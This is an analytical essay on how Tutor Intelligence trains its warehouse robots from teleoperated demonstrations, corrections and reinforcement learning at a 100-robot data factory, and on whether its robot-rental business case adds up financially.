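Tutor's models learn from recordings of robots at work, including the corrections that remote tutors make. Such recordings are far scarcer than text. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, notes that the language model GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) and that the world's stock of good, accessible text is around 300 trillion tokens. By contrast, the largest datasets in robot research around 2023 held a few tens of hours of recordings, according to IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*. Researchers at 21 institutions then pooled their recordings into a collection called Open X, which contains about 2,000 hours, roughly what one full-time employee works in a year.

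Ordinary video, such as a film of someone packing a box, doesn't fill the gap because it supplies only images. In Watertown News' *Robotics Company Builds on Watertown's History of Manufacturing in Former Mill Building*, Emily Spector, Tutor's head of business operations, listed the data a robot needs: images, perhaps 3D data, the angle of every joint, the way the gripper approaches an object, and the instruction the robot was following.

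### Learning from demonstrations

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Engineers usually start from a vision-language model that already connects pictures with words, so the network can recognize a bottle of hand lotion before it learns to control an arm. They then add a part that produces the movements. In *GR00T N1* (2025), an open model for humanoid robots, this part is a diffusion transformer, a network that refines random numbers step by step into a plausible movement.

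Next, a person steers the robot through the task, for example picking up the lotion and putting it in a box. A computer saves the images, the joint angles and the person's commands, typically 30 to 60 times a second. During training, software gives the network the images from one moment of the recording, along with the instruction, and has it predict the next short stretch of movement. The software then compares the prediction with what the person did and adjusts the network slightly to reduce the difference. Researchers call this method behavioral cloning. A 20-second demonstration at 30 frames a second provides 600 training examples. On the job, the robot carries out part of the predicted movement, takes new images and predicts again.

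A well-known weakness of cloning is that small errors compound. If the arm drifts a centimeter off the path the demonstrators took, the images differ slightly from those in the recordings, so the next prediction is a little worse and the arm drifts further. Skilled demonstrators seldom make such mistakes, so their recordings contain few examples of how to recover.

The recordings are also expensive. Potter points out that each one requires a real robot and a human operator, who often can't feel the object, and that only a fraction of the recordings seems useful for training.

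### Learning from the robot's own attempts

The remedy for drifting is to let the robot try the task by itself and use its mistakes to train it. Gruenstein told Koetsier that the Sonny robots begin with demonstrations and then make their own attempts, which people score. Tutor uses the scores for reinforcement learning, which makes movements that led to good scores more likely and those that led to bad scores less likely. Tutor then repeats the cycle.

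A person can score a robot's attempt as a failure in a second, without touching the controls, but the score doesn't show which movement caused the failure. A correction takes longer, but it gives the model an example of the right movement from the bad position the robot reached, and the original demonstrations lack such examples.

*I3L* (2026) gives an idea of how quickly a robot learns from corrections. Three operators with different amounts of experience taught a robot arm to hang up a mug, each supervising three rounds of 25 attempts. The share of the robot's work that they had to take over fell from 34.6 to 19.9 percent for the first operator, from 16.1 to 11.8 for the second and from 16.4 to 14.7 for the third. These shares are cumulative, so the final figures include the first round. If all attempts took equally long, the first operator took over for about 13 percent of the time in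 the last two rounds. That operator's improvement is large for 75 attempts, but the third operator's result shows that it isn't guaranteed. Hanging up a mug is also a much narrower task than warehouse work.

### Data Factory 1 and Ti0

Tutor runs this cycle on the 100 Sonny robots in Data Factory 1 (DF1), with 45 to 50 remote tutors and some staff on site. Construction Dive reported from the April 2026 tour that the robots practiced on objects such as lotion bottles and packets of fruit snacks, while employees with handheld devices checked whether each attempt worked.

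Tutor introduced a model called Ti0 with DF1. According to Dotson, it is a VLA model with 4.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. At two bytes per parameter, it would take up about 9 gigabytes, which fits on a computer that a robot can carry, so Sonny need not depend on the cloud to move. Members of Tutor's research team discussed how the company collects demonstrations and corrections at scale in *Ep#85* of the RoboPapers podcast.

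Tutor told Demaitre that a rare fault that one robot would take eight hours to reveal shows up in five minutes among the 100 robots at DF1. That is right on average, since eight hours divided by 100 is 4.8 minutes, but faults come at random. If a fault occurs once every eight robot-hours on average, the chance of seeing it among 100 robots within five minutes is about 65 percent, and Tutor would have to wait 14 minutes to be 95 percent sure of seeing it. The claim also doesn't cover faults that build up slowly, such as a gripper that wears out after a week.

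Tutor also says it can "detect and correct" faults 100 times faster. That is a fair claim about detection, but correcting a fault still means collecting examples, retraining the model and testing it again, and a hundred robots speed up only some of that work.

The larger benefit may be accurate measurement. Robot researchers often test a policy on ten attempts per task, and a policy that succeeds 80 percent of the time will succeed on all ten about one time in nine. If each robot in DF1 makes one attempt a minute, the hall's robots will make 6,000 attempts an hour, enough to measure a success rate of 95 percent to within about half a percentage point, as long as the attempts are independent. Tutor could therefore find out within an hour whether a change to Ti0 had helped, while a laboratory with one robot would have to run it continuously for more than four days.

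### Ten thousand hours a week

Tutor also says DF1 can produce about 10,000 hours of training data a week. The figure comes from the company's LinkedIn page, according to Hoodline's *Robot Army Punches In At Watertown Data Factory, Stirring Job Jitters* (2026), a local news report written with AI assistance. This is the hall's capacity, and its usual output may be lower.

Spread over 100 robots, 10,000 hours a week is 100 hours per robot, or a little over 14 hours every day, which is possible for a machine. But 50 remote tutors working 40 hours a week supply only 2,000 hours, so direct teleoperation could account for at most a fifth of the total. Most of the data must therefore come from robots working by themselves while each tutor watches about five of them.

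This fits Gruenstein's account of the training cycle, but it makes the weekly figure less impressive. Ten thousand hours of skilled demonstration would be five times the whole of Open X, but these hours are mostly unaided attempts, which are worth less per hour, particularly in April, when most attempts failed. Failures are useful for reinforcement learning and for finding faults, but a model should not imitate them.

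### When two people move at different speeds

Dozens of people demonstrate the same tasks, and their habits get into the data. Suppose two remote tutors move an arm along the same 60-centimeter path to an item, one in two seconds and the other in four. Halfway along, the two recordings' camera images are almost identical. One second later, the faster tutor's arm has reached the item and its gripper is closing, while the slower tutor's is still 15 centimeters away with the gripper open. A model that learned to predict the average would stop 7.5 centimeters short with its gripper half closed.

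Tutor deals with this before training through a step it calls velocity normalization, which it told Demaitre "aligns the speed profiles of demonstrations across different teleoperators". In the example, software could stretch the fast recording and compress the slow one so that both last three seconds. One second after the halfway point, both would then show the arm 10 centimeters from the item with the gripper open, so they would no longer conflict.

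Diffusion models should be less affected by the conflict, because they can pick one of several plausible movements instead of averaging them. Even so, in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025), Shi, Chen and colleagues found that removing speed differences helped GO-1, a diffusion-based model. They trained a small model to estimate how fast the robot should move in each scene, then slowed down or sped up each snippet of training data to match. This preserved real differences in strategy, such as going around an obstacle on the left or the right.

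*Is Diversity All You Need?* (2026), a set of detailed notes on the paper, reports that the average score on four household tasks rose from 0.46 to 0.53, where 1 is perfect. The model gained about as much elsewhere from 2.5 times as much data. Pouring water improved most, from 0.20 to 0.32, and wiping a table least, from 0.66 to 0.70. The notes also point out that the researchers ran only about ten trials per scenario, gave no error bars, and never compared data from one demonstrator with data from many. Their evidence that differences between demonstrators hurt training is therefore indirect, since it rests on the improvement they saw after correcting for those differences.

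A second study found a bigger effect with a different method. Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robotic Imitation Learning via Trajectory Standardization*, thinned out each recording so that every step from one saved point to the next contained about the same amount of "information". They defined this as

information = λ₁ × distance moved + λ₂ × total acceleration,

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. A pause involves neither movement nor acceleration, so it almost disappears. When a demonstrator deliberately slows down before a delicate grasp, the arm moves little but its speed changes a lot, so those points stay. The usual method, which keeps every third point, can't tell the two apart. On three real tasks, the new method improved success rates by about 25 percent over the usual one. The researchers tested it with two models, one of them π0.5 from the San Francisco company Physical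 Intelligence.

Tutor calls its method novel. The details may be new, but Shi and colleagues published the general idea almost a year before Tutor described its method to Demaitre. They also noted that normalizing speed doesn't work for tasks such as table tennis, where the right speed depends on another moving object. Most warehouse items lie still in a bin, but picking them off a moving conveyor could raise the same problem.

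Even perfectly consistent demonstrations may be too slow. According to *Faster Imitation by Re-timing Demonstrations Within the Controller Limit* (2026), people who steer robots use only a third to two thirds of the movement that the controller allows at each step, and they are about as slow in the easy parts as in the hard ones. Engineers can speed up the recordings and retrain the model, and recent methods reach two to three times the original speed before the success rate collapses. The paper attributes the collapse to the arm's physical limits. Past a certain point, the sped-up data requires the arm to move further in one step than it can, so the robot is never in the recorded position.

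At $14 an hour, Sonny would have to work at 59 percent of a packer's speed to match the packer's cost per item. If a remote tutor steers the robot at a quarter of a packer's speed, a policy that copies the tutor at double speed would reach 50 percent, and one at triple speed 75 percent. Imitation alone could therefore leave Sonny either too slow or fast enough to match the packer's cost. If it is too slow, reinforcement learning, which can reward speed directly, may have to make up the difference.

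Better operators would help too. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found beginners move more slowly, make more errors and produce less stable recordings than experts. The paper describes software, built at Siemens, that checks each recording for jerky motion, stalls, repeated opening and closing of the gripper, and joints near their limits, then tells the operator what to change. In a trial with three beginners, the one who received this feedback improved fastest. The trial was too small to prove much, but the software would suit a company with dozens of remote operators in three countries.

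### Other ways to get the data

Tutor's method is one of several, and its competitors are betting that they can get enough data more cheaply or from more varied sources.

Physical Intelligence trains its models on data from many different robots and tasks. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues sent robots into homes that were not in the training data to do chores such as closing a microwave. The company's later model, π0.7, folded clothes with two industrial arms after learning to fold only on much smaller, hobby-grade ones, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026), which relied on the company's account. The model had used the industrial arms for other jobs but had not been trained on any folding demonstrations with them. This is some of the best evidence that a skill can move from one machine to another. Tutor needs similar transfer between robots if Cassie's years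 of paid work are to benefit Sonny.

A model may not need training data from many types of robot, though. Shi and colleagues trained one model on data from a single type and another on data from 22 types. On a robot that was in neither dataset, the first model scored 0.45 and the second 0.40. Clean, consistent data seems to have made up for the lack of variety, which is encouraging for Tutor because it makes only two robots.

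**People without robots.** Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An F1 aerodynamicist just raised $55m to teach factory robots* that a start-up called microagi pays 20,000 people in 15 countries to film themselves working. Filming is cheap and captures natural speed and skill, but human hands differ from grippers, and the film doesn't record joint angles or force. Handheld grippers are a compromise, since a person works with the robot's hand but without the rest of the robot. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RDT2*, collected more than 10,000 hours of data this way for a model meant to run on robots it wasn't trained on. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, from the phone maker Xiaomi, draws on over 100,000 hours of real-world handling. The model is trained first on data that isn't tied to any robot, then on data from real robots.

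**Simulation.** A simulated robot costs almost nothing to run and can practice much faster than a real one. Skild AI, a robotics company, gave its S1 model more than 140 years of simulated soccer before testing it on real robots, according to Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer* (2026). That is over 1.2 million hours, which DF1 would need more than two years to match at its advertised rate. Simulation works best where the physics is well understood, such as a robot's own balance. Sonny has to pick up crinkled snack bags that slide against each other, which are much harder to simulate accurately. Tutor also uses simulation, according to the Robot Report article that Simplify reprints, but trains mainly on real objects.

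**Touch.** Cameras can't measure how hard a gripper is squeezing. Li's (2025) thesis on teaching robots dexterous skills describes FACTR, a remote-control system that lets the operator feel the forces on the robot's arm. This should improve demonstrations of tasks that depend on contact, such as pushing an item into a tight box. Tutor's reliance on cheap cameras suits boxes and bottles but could become a handicap in the assembly work Tutor hopes to give Sonny later.

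Tesla's plan resembles Tutor's on a much larger scale. Elon Musk says the company needs 10,000 to 20,000 of its Optimus humanoids practicing in an "academy" because it lacks training data (Stanciuc, 2026, *Musk says training Tesla's Optimus robots is like raising a toddler*). If a general-purpose robot requires that many, DF1 is at least a hundred times too small to train one. But Tutor only needs a robot that picks and packs supermarket goods reliably, and nobody has established how many practice robots that takes.

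These results can't show which method is best, because each company chose its own tasks and its own definition of success. The methods also work well together. *GR00T N1*, for example, was trained on data from real robots, human videos and synthetic data.

### How much more data helps

Language models improve steadily and predictably with more data. It was still unclear whether, and under what conditions, the same holds for robots, whose data comes from different bodies, sensors and controls. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) therefore designed a controlled study of VLA models.

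Shi and colleagues measured one version of the effect by giving their model varying amounts of general training, then fine-tuning it on the four household tasks. The model scored 0.28 with no general training, 0.47 with 100,000 demonstrations, 0.53 with 250,000, and 0.58 with a million. Each increase in data raised the score, but by less than the one before. On the curve they fitted, each doubling of the data closes only about 5 percent of the remaining gap to a perfect score. Halving the gap would take nearly 6,000 times as much data, or about 1,000 times based on the measured points, which rise slightly more steeply than the curve.

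On that evidence, getting from 58 percent to the 99.9 percent expected on a packing line takes both general demonstrations and practice on the specific job, with corrections and scores, until the robot rarely fails. Tutor's approach of choosing a few commercial tasks and drilling them on 100 robots is therefore sensible.

The kind of data also matters. Shi and colleagues compared two training sets, each a tenth the size of the full collection. One contained a few tasks chosen for their relevance to the test, and the other was a random sample of the full collection. The model trained on the random sample scored 0.10 higher on average and 0.26 higher on making a sandwich, even though the sample contained fewer examples of the skills in the test. Hours are therefore a poor measure of a dataset's value, and the totals below are only roughly comparable.

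| Dataset | Hours | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open X | About 2,000 | Robots at 21 institutions |
| RDT2 | Over 10,000 | People with handheld grippers |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Over 100,000 | Real-world handling, much of it without a robot |
| Data Factory 1 | About 10,000 a week, by Tutor's account | 100 Sonny robots, mostly working by themselves |

If the DF1 figure is right and Tutor sustained that rate, DF1 would pass Xiaomi's total in about ten weeks. But all of DF1's hours come from one room, one type of robot and a limited set of objects, so a hundred thousand hours from thousands of kitchens and workshops probably contain more variety.

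### What paid work can teach

Customers' sites offer the variety that DF1 lacks. Spector told Watertown News that DF1 lets Tutor "be our own customer", but she called live production data the best and most valuable in the world. Union Square Ventures makes the same argument about the corrections that remote tutors supply at customers' sites.

The robots' paid work for customers provides relatively few hours for now. A hundred robots on single shifts work about 200,000 hours a year, while DF1 would produce 520,000 at full capacity. Paid work would overtake that at around 260 robots. Tutor expects to have 1,000 robots under contract by the end of 2027. On single shifts, they would work 2 million hours a year, almost four times DF1's output.

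Most of those hours would be repetitive. At 14 cases a minute, Cassie moves 6,720 cases in an eight-hour shift, and on many lines the cases are identical. After the first few hundred, the model learns very little from another one. The corrections are more useful. If each robot needs three minutes of help an hour, as in the earlier illustration, 100 robots would generate 10,000 hours of corrections a year. Tutor claims DF1 records that much in a week, but the corrections would be concentrated on real failures.

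Some customers provide much better training data than others. A robot at Y International, with its 5,000 products every 45 days, encounters more new boxes in a month than it might in ten years at a cereal plant. A company that wanted the best data would seek out such customers and perhaps charge them less, even though they are the most expensive to serve. Tutor's aim of earning money now can therefore conflict with its aim of collecting data for later.

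Paid work plausibly makes a robot better at the job it already does. Productiv now programs new products much faster, which could be due to better models, better software tools or more experienced staff. Andreessen Horowitz is counting on something more ambitious, that specialized skills will lead to general ones. The first real test for Tutor is whether the millions of boxes Cassie has moved with its single suction gripper help Sonny pick up a bag of crisps with two sets of fingers.

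The evidence from elsewhere is mixed. π0.7's folding suggests that skills can transfer between machines, and the sandwich result suggests that training on other tasks helps with a new one. But both models learned from deliberately varied data, whereas a palletizer's work is narrow. No published study appears to have directly tested whether data from a robot's paid work improves its performance on other jobs. Sonny might learn something from Cassie's recordings about how boxes look, where their edges are and how the shared arms respond to commands, but it could hardly learn from them how hard to squeeze.

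Tutor could test this better than almost anyone. It would train two versions of Ti0, one with Cassie's production data and one without, and run both across the 100 robots on a task that neither had practiced. At 6,000 attempts an hour, Tutor could detect a difference of two or three percentage points in success rate in an afternoon. A clear gain would be the strongest support yet for the company's flywheel. Without one, Cassie would still be a useful product, but Tutor would have to train Sonny mostly in Watertown, at its own expense.

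The rarest situations will be a problem. The roboticist Taskin Padir told The Boston Globe, in remarks that Hoodline repeats, that no operator can train a system for every situation that may arise. More data makes unfamiliar situations rarer, but robots then have to run for more hours to find each one that remains.

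## The case for investing, premise by premise

What Gruenstein and his investors have written about Tutor adds up to an argument with five premises:

1. Many American factories and warehouses want robots and have none.
2. Robots can earn money before they are autonomous.
3. Paid work yields data that improves the models.
4. Better models let each remote tutor serve more robots.
5. Prices hold while costs fall.

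If all five premises are true, a large enough fleet becomes profitable. A modest rental business could survive even if the third and fourth were false, since it needs only willing customers, useful robots and a price above cost. But venture investors want the much larger returns that better models might bring.

### How many sites want a robot

Gruenstein calls robots "a rounding error" in the physical economy, according to TrustList. His figure of 38,000 robots installed in the United States in 2025 matches the preliminary count in *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026), published by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association. That count was up 11 percent on the year before. Manufacturing Dive (2026) reported that only 2018 and 2022 were stronger, and that installations had fallen in the previous two years.

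Gruenstein's figure of 38,000 covers only industrial robots installed in one year. Car makers took 13,500 of them, which leaves 24,500 for everyone else. The IFR counts service robots separately, including 117,000 for transport and logistics worldwide in 2025, according to its *New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal* (2026). American warehouses therefore bought more robots than Gruenstein's figure suggests. US factories already had 393,700 industrial robots at work in 2024, according to the IFR's *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio* (2025).

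His claim that nine in ten factories and warehouses have no robot is, if anything, low for factories. Only 6.4 percent of manufacturing plants had one in 2022, according to Census Bureau data analyzed in *The Robots Nobody Bought*, from the robotics newsletter The Body Problem. The Census Bureau's *Manufacturing Industrial Robotic Equipment* (2025) describes the data as experimental, with a response rate of 60 percent. The data don't cover warehouses, so the claim remains unchecked for them.

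But a plant without a robot may not want one. In a separate federal survey from 2023, 8.3 percent of manufacturers used robots and 55 percent called them "not applicable" to their business. That leaves at most 37 percent that have no robot and might see a use for one. Many of the plants without robots are also tiny, and a workshop that ships two pallets a week has no use for a palletizer at any hourly price. Among plants with five workers or fewer, 1.6 percent had robots, compared with 41 percent of those with a thousand or more.

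Even so, small firms that could use robots often go without. The Body Problem calculates that, among firms that said robots applied to their business, about 19 percent of the smallest used them, compared with 79 percent of the largest. For software, the figures were 78 and 92 percent. The newsletter attributes the difference to the cost of fitting a robot to a particular building, which a large plant can spread over far more units. Tutor's offer removes much of that cost, and Union Square Ventures expects it to open the market to mid-sized manufacturers and family businesses.

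The mid-sized plants look more promising than the family businesses. Manufacturers spent $3.9 billion on robotic equipment in a single year, and plants with roughly 100 to 500 workers accounted for more than a third of it. These plants have enough work to keep a palletizer busy, but integrators already know them well.

Estimates of the whole market vary widely. American businesses invested $12.96 billion in robotic equipment in 2022, or 1.1 percent of their spending on equipment, according to the Census Bureau's *Capital Expenditures for Robotic Equipment*. *Why We Backed Rhoda AI* (2026), by the venture firm Mayfield, puts the market for "physical AI" at $30 trillion, about a quarter of the world's annual output. A more useful figure is the cost of the workers whose jobs Tutor's robots might do. The United States has about 3.5 million jobs for hand laborers and packers, which cost employers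 roughly $52,000 a year each with benefits, or about $180 billion in total. That is 14 times what American businesses spent on robots in 2022. Tutor's robots can do only part of that work, but a company with 1,000 robots would need only a tiny fraction of it. Demand probably won't limit Tutor for years, provided its robots are cheap and reliable enough.

### Earning money before autonomy

A person drove Tutor's first pilot robot the whole time, so Tutor has already shown that a customer will accept a robot that can't work alone. *Robotics Needs Fewer Roboticists*, from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argues that the industry's main obstacles are now reliability, ease of integration, speed of improvement and unit economics, meaning the profit or loss on each robot. It adds that even perfectly autonomous robots would need custom grippers, monitoring, safety systems and a way for people to take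 over remotely. On this view, remote tutors are a normal part of the product.

Tutor can earn income before its robots are autonomous and still lose money, though. A robot that needs a Watertown tutor's full attention brings in $14 an hour and costs about $28 in labor. In *The New Business of AI (and How It’s Different From Traditional Software)*, a16z partners Casado and Bornstein (2020) raised a related concern, doubting that AI companies would resemble traditional software businesses. A software company can serve one more customer at almost no cost, whereas Tutor has to build another robot, install it and help it when it gets stuck.

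The other worry is that patient deployment could be wasted effort. In *Many Small Steps for Robot, One Giant Leap for Mankind*, McCormick and Beard describe a common belief in the industry that robots will become valuable in giant leaps, once companies apply enough computing power. If a rival released a model in 2028 that could run any robot arm, Tutor's years of correcting Cassie would lose much of their value. But somebody would still have to install the robots, repair them and respond when they stopped. Tutor could run the rival's model on its own machines and keep its customers, although it would then be a rental company with no special advantage in AI.

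### Better data and fewer tutors per robot

Union Square Ventures argues that unique data has become harder to defend in software but easier in robotics, because each deployed robot collects data that competitors can't easily copy. Tutor also earns money while its robots collect this data, whereas a laboratory has to pay to collect it.

Some rivals can afford to pay people for demonstrations. Asplund reports in *Mike Xia, CEO of Anvil Robotics, on humanoid vs. non-humanoid robots* that Physical Intelligence has raised $1 billion and Skild AI $2 billion. At an assumed $20 an hour for a person's time, $100 million would buy 5 million hours of demonstrations, before the cost of the robots. A thousand Tutor robots on single shifts would need two and a half years to log that many hours. Tutor's advantage therefore has to come from the corrections made when robots fail on real production lines,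 rather than from the volume of data. A laboratory would struggle to stage those failures.

No one has yet proven that those corrections make a robot better at other jobs. If they don't, Tutor won't get the general-purpose robot that a16z hopes for, but it can still make Cassie better at stacking boxes. Even there, the investors claim more than the results support. Union Square Ventures says the time between a robot first seeing something and handling it on its own shrinks to minutes, while Productiv reported needing a day to program a new SKU.

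Gruenstein's next condition is that the number of tutors grows more slowly than the number of robots. Tutor can probably meet it, but the savings from giving each tutor more robots shrink quickly. At $6 for a tutor-hour, going from one robot per tutor to five saves $4.80 per robot-hour, while going from ten to twenty saves only 30 cents. Beyond that point, a better model raises profit mainly by making the robot faster, reducing repair visits or making the robot able to do new jobs.

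A rising number of robots per tutor is also weak evidence that the models are improving, because a larger fleet needs fewer spare tutors per robot even if the models stay the same. The ratio could also fall while the models improve, if Tutor deploys many Sonnys.

### Whether the price can hold

Tutor has charged $14 to $18 an hour since 2025, while Cassie has become stronger and faster. Wages are also rising. If they grow 3 percent a year and Tutor keeps the same percentage discount to wages, its $14 price will rise to about $16.20 in five years. Meanwhile, its costs should fall. Jon Quick, chief executive of the automation company Launchpad Build AI, said in The Robot Report's *5 million robots are now at work in factories worldwide* (2026) that capabilities are "increasing exponentially, while costs are coming down".

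But wages only limit what a customer will pay. Once several suppliers offer a similar robot, competition pushes the price toward the cost of providing one, and cheaper hardware lowers that cost for every supplier.

Suppose a robot costs $80,000 to build and install, works 2,000 hours a year for five years, and needs $3.60 an hour of repairs and remote help. Its owner breaks even at $11.60 an hour, so a rival has little room to undercut Tutor's $14 price. If the cost of the robot halves, the break-even price falls to $7.60, and a rival could charge $9 and still make money. Tutor's costs would also fall by $4 an hour, but if it had to match the $9 price, its margin would shrink from $2.40 an hour to $1.40. Customers would benefit from the cheaper hardware, but Tutor's investors would get less than they do now.

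Tutor has many potential rivals. Formic rents out robots and is moving toward general-purpose ones. Four established makers, ABB, Fanuc, KUKA and Yaskawa, hold 75 percent of the market for industrial arms, according to the investment publication Colossus. Alexander (2026) reported in *Tesla and Amazon are building the workforce a 1921 play imagined* that the humanoid maker Agility has gone public and that Tesla has begun early production of Optimus. New companies can also start without designing an arm, since Anvil Robotics sells arms and developer kits to hundreds of AI teams.

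Some of these competitors threaten Tutor less than others. The Sacra interview with Anvil's chief executive describes humanoids as overengineered for much of the near-term work in packing and logistics, which supports Tutor's choice of wheels and simple grippers. The established arm makers mostly sell machines, not hours of work. A plant manager whose palletizer works also has good reason not to replace it, because a few dollars an hour is small compared with the cost of a stopped line.

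This protection is real but limited. Month-to-month terms make Tutor's robot easy to try, but a rival could copy those terms and be just as easy to try. Tutor has kept its price for about two years in a young market, which is weak evidence of what it could charge once several companies offer the same service.

### What 1,000 robots would earn

Tutor forecasts that its fleet under contract will pass 1,000 robots before 2028. The table shows the yearly revenue 1,000 robots would bring in if all of them were working and every customer paid by the hour.

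| Paid hours per robot per year | Revenue at $14 an hour | Revenue at $18 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (one shift) | $28 million | $36 million |
| 4,000 (two shifts) | $56 million | $72 million |
| 6,000 (three shifts) | $84 million | $108 million |

The fleet would first earn these sums in 2028. If it grew steadily from 200 to 1,000 robots during 2027, it would average 600 robots, and revenue that year would be about $17 million if they all worked single shifts at the lowest price. The starting figure of 200 is a guess, because Tutor doesn't publish the current size of its fleet.

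Fanuc had a stock market value of about $36 billion on annual revenue of about $5.5 billion, according to Activant Capital's *Robots* (2026). At the same multiple of 6.5 times revenue, Tutor's 1,000 robots would make the company worth between $180 million and $710 million. Investors usually pay more for fast growth, but Fanuc is an established manufacturer and Tutor would have to keep buying robots to grow. For a typical venture return, Tutor probably needs either many thousands of robots or a model that is valuable in its own right.

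### How long a robot takes to pay for itself

The payback period is the time a robot needs to earn back what Tutor spent on it:

payback in years = build cost ÷ (paid hours per year × (price − tutor cost − service cost))

Tutor Intelligence publishes none of its costs, so every cost in the next table is an assumption, chosen to show the range. The price is $14 an hour, and the tutor and service costs are also per hour. Service covers repairs, spare parts and site visits. The build cost includes delivery and installation.

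| Assumptions | Build cost | Tutor cost per hour | Service cost per hour | Payback at 2,000 hours a year | At 4,000 | At 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | $40,000 | $0.30 | $2.00 | 1.7 years | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Middle | $80,000 | $0.60 | $3.00 | 3.8 years | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Unfavorable | $120,000 | $2.80 | $5.00 | 9.7 years | 4.8 | 3.2 |

In the middle case, a robot working one shift earns $10.40 an hour after tutor and service costs, or $20,800 a year. Halving the tutor cost again would shorten the payback period by little more than a month, while adding a second shift would shorten it by almost two years. Charging $10 an hour instead of $14 would lengthen it to more than six years, and a better model would replace some robots before then.

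Utilization, the share of available hours in which a robot does paid work, therefore matters more to the investment than the number of robots per tutor. A single-shift robot does paid work for less than a quarter of the hours in a year. But on the earlier assumptions for a $150,000 machine, a plant that uses a robot for more than about 3,400 hours a year would do better to buy one. Tutor can sell such a plant a robot and a service plan, but it then gives up the hourly income that makes a busy robot so profitable.

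Payback also leaves out the cost of running the company. In the middle case, 1,000 single-shift robots earn $20.8 million a year after tutor and service costs. If each lasts five years, replacing them costs $16 million a year, which leaves $4.8 million. Tutor had more than 60 employees in December 2025. At an assumed $150,000 each, they would cost at least $9 million a year, before spending on computers or Data Factory 1. On two shifts, the same fleet would leave $25.6 million, which could probably support the company. The claim that a large fleet becomes profitable therefore holds at 1,000 robots only if they work well beyond one shift, cost less than $80,000 each or earn more than $14 an hour.

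### Paying for robots before they earn

Tutor usually keeps ownership of its robots, so it has to buy each one's arm, cameras and motors months before the first payment. Its promise to deliver within 30 days of signing makes this worse, because it presumably has to keep parts or finished robots in stock.

Growth increases the need for cash. Suppose Tutor adds 50 robots a month on the middle assumptions, all on single shifts. After a year it has spent $48 million on 600 robots and earned back less than $6 million, so it is $42 million short even if every robot works as planned. Building all 1,000 would cost $80 million, more than the whole Series B. Tutor has already built some of them, but it also wants to spend part of the money on training its model.

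Venture capital is an expensive way to pay for machines. Venture investors accept a high risk of losing everything in the hope of making many times their money. A founder who sells them shares to buy robot arms gives up part of the company for equipment with a modest, fairly predictable return. Companies that own large fleets of trucks or rental cars normally borrow against the vehicles. If a lender covered 70 percent of each robot's cost, Tutor would need $24 million of its own money for 1,000 robots instead of $80 million.

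A lender would first want several years of records on how many hours the robots work, how often they break and how long customers keep them. It would also want to know what a repossessed robot is worth. The industrial arm would sell, but a Cassie without Tutor's software and remote tutors might be worth little more than its arm.

Monthly contracts make the lender's problem harder. A four-year loan of $56,000 at 10 percent interest costs about $1,420 a month. In the middle case, a single-shift robot earns $1,733 a month after tutor and service costs, so it can stand idle for only about two months a year and still cover the loan. Tutor has not announced any borrowing against its robots. If it does borrow, the terms will be a useful sign of whether the robots stay busy, because a lender can earn only interest and so has more reason than a venture investor to check.

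### What "under contract" is worth

At $14 an hour on single shifts, 1,000 robots under contract would bring in about $28 million a year. If customers can leave monthly, only one month of that revenue, about $2.3 million, is committed, and the rest depends on customers choosing to stay.

Whether a robot earns back its cost depends heavily on how many customers leave each month. If 2 percent leave, the average customer stays for 50 months, and in the middle case the robot earns about $87,000 in that time, enough to cover the $80,000 it cost. If 5 percent leave, the average stay falls to 20 months and the earnings to $35,000. At 10 percent, they fall to 10 months and $17,000. Tutor can move a returned robot to another site, but it has to pay for transport and a new installation, and the robot earns nothing in between.

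The evidence on retention is encouraging but limited. Some customers have added robots, but Tutor has not published the share who leave. An investor could reasonably value a customer who has paid month to month for three years more highly than a new one on a two-year contract, because the first has had many chances to leave. Most of Tutor's customers are too new to have had that many chances.

### Other robotics deals and a16z's bets

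Robotics companies raised about $42 billion in 2025, roughly 9 percent of the world's venture funding, according to The Sixth Source's *Beyond the Browser*, an investor's newsletter. Tutor's $75 million is small compared with that total and with several rounds from 2026.

| Company | Raised in 2026 | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Skild AI | $1.4 billion | Models for many kinds of robot |
| NEURA Robotics | Up to $1.4 billion | Series C; humanoids and other robots |
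| Rhoda AI | $450 million | Series A; factory robots |
| Bedrock Robotics | $270 million | Series B |
| Humanoid | $152 million | Valued at $1.35 billion |
| Eka Robotics | $150 million | Series A led by a16z |
| Mytra | $120 million | Series C; supply-chain robots |
| Embo | $110 million | Led by a16z |
| Tutor | $75 million | Series B led by a16z |
| Formic | $50 million | Rents out factory robots |

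The Skild and Bedrock figures also come from the newsletter. NEURA Robotics announced its round in June, and Mayfield announced Rhoda's in March. The Mytra figure comes from Garfinkle's *Mytra raises $120 million Series C to scale supply chain robotics* (2026), and the Humanoid figure comes from SiliconANGLE's *Humanoid raises $152M at $1.35B valuation to bring human-like robots into factories* (2026).

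These sums are poor evidence of commercial success. Activant Capital notes that the humanoid maker Figure, after shipping about 150 robots, reached a valuation of $39 billion, more than that of Fanuc, which has over a million robots installed. Tutor's smaller round could reflect a more realistic price, a smaller need for cash or less enthusiasm among investors. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing its valuation.

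a16z has led rounds for Tutor, Eka and Embo, which use different methods. A venture fund can make money if one of the three is a very large success and the other two fail. The investment in Tutor therefore suggests that a16z sees a reasonable chance of such a success, but not that it considers learning from paid work the best way to train robots. Somebody who could invest only in Tutor would take a much bigger risk than a16z.

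The firm's own essays also support different approaches. A page on a16z's American Dynamism practice argues for a shared robotics platform and says companies have historically worked in isolation, each collecting its own data, configuring its own hardware and building its own intelligence layer. Tutor does all three. But a16z's *Investing in Mind Robotics*, about another maker of factory robots, predicts that the winners will be teams that combine intelligence, hardware and deployment, an argument that Tutor fits closely. That essay credits Raghuram, who gave a16z's reasons for backing Tutor, with helping on the Mind Robotics deal.

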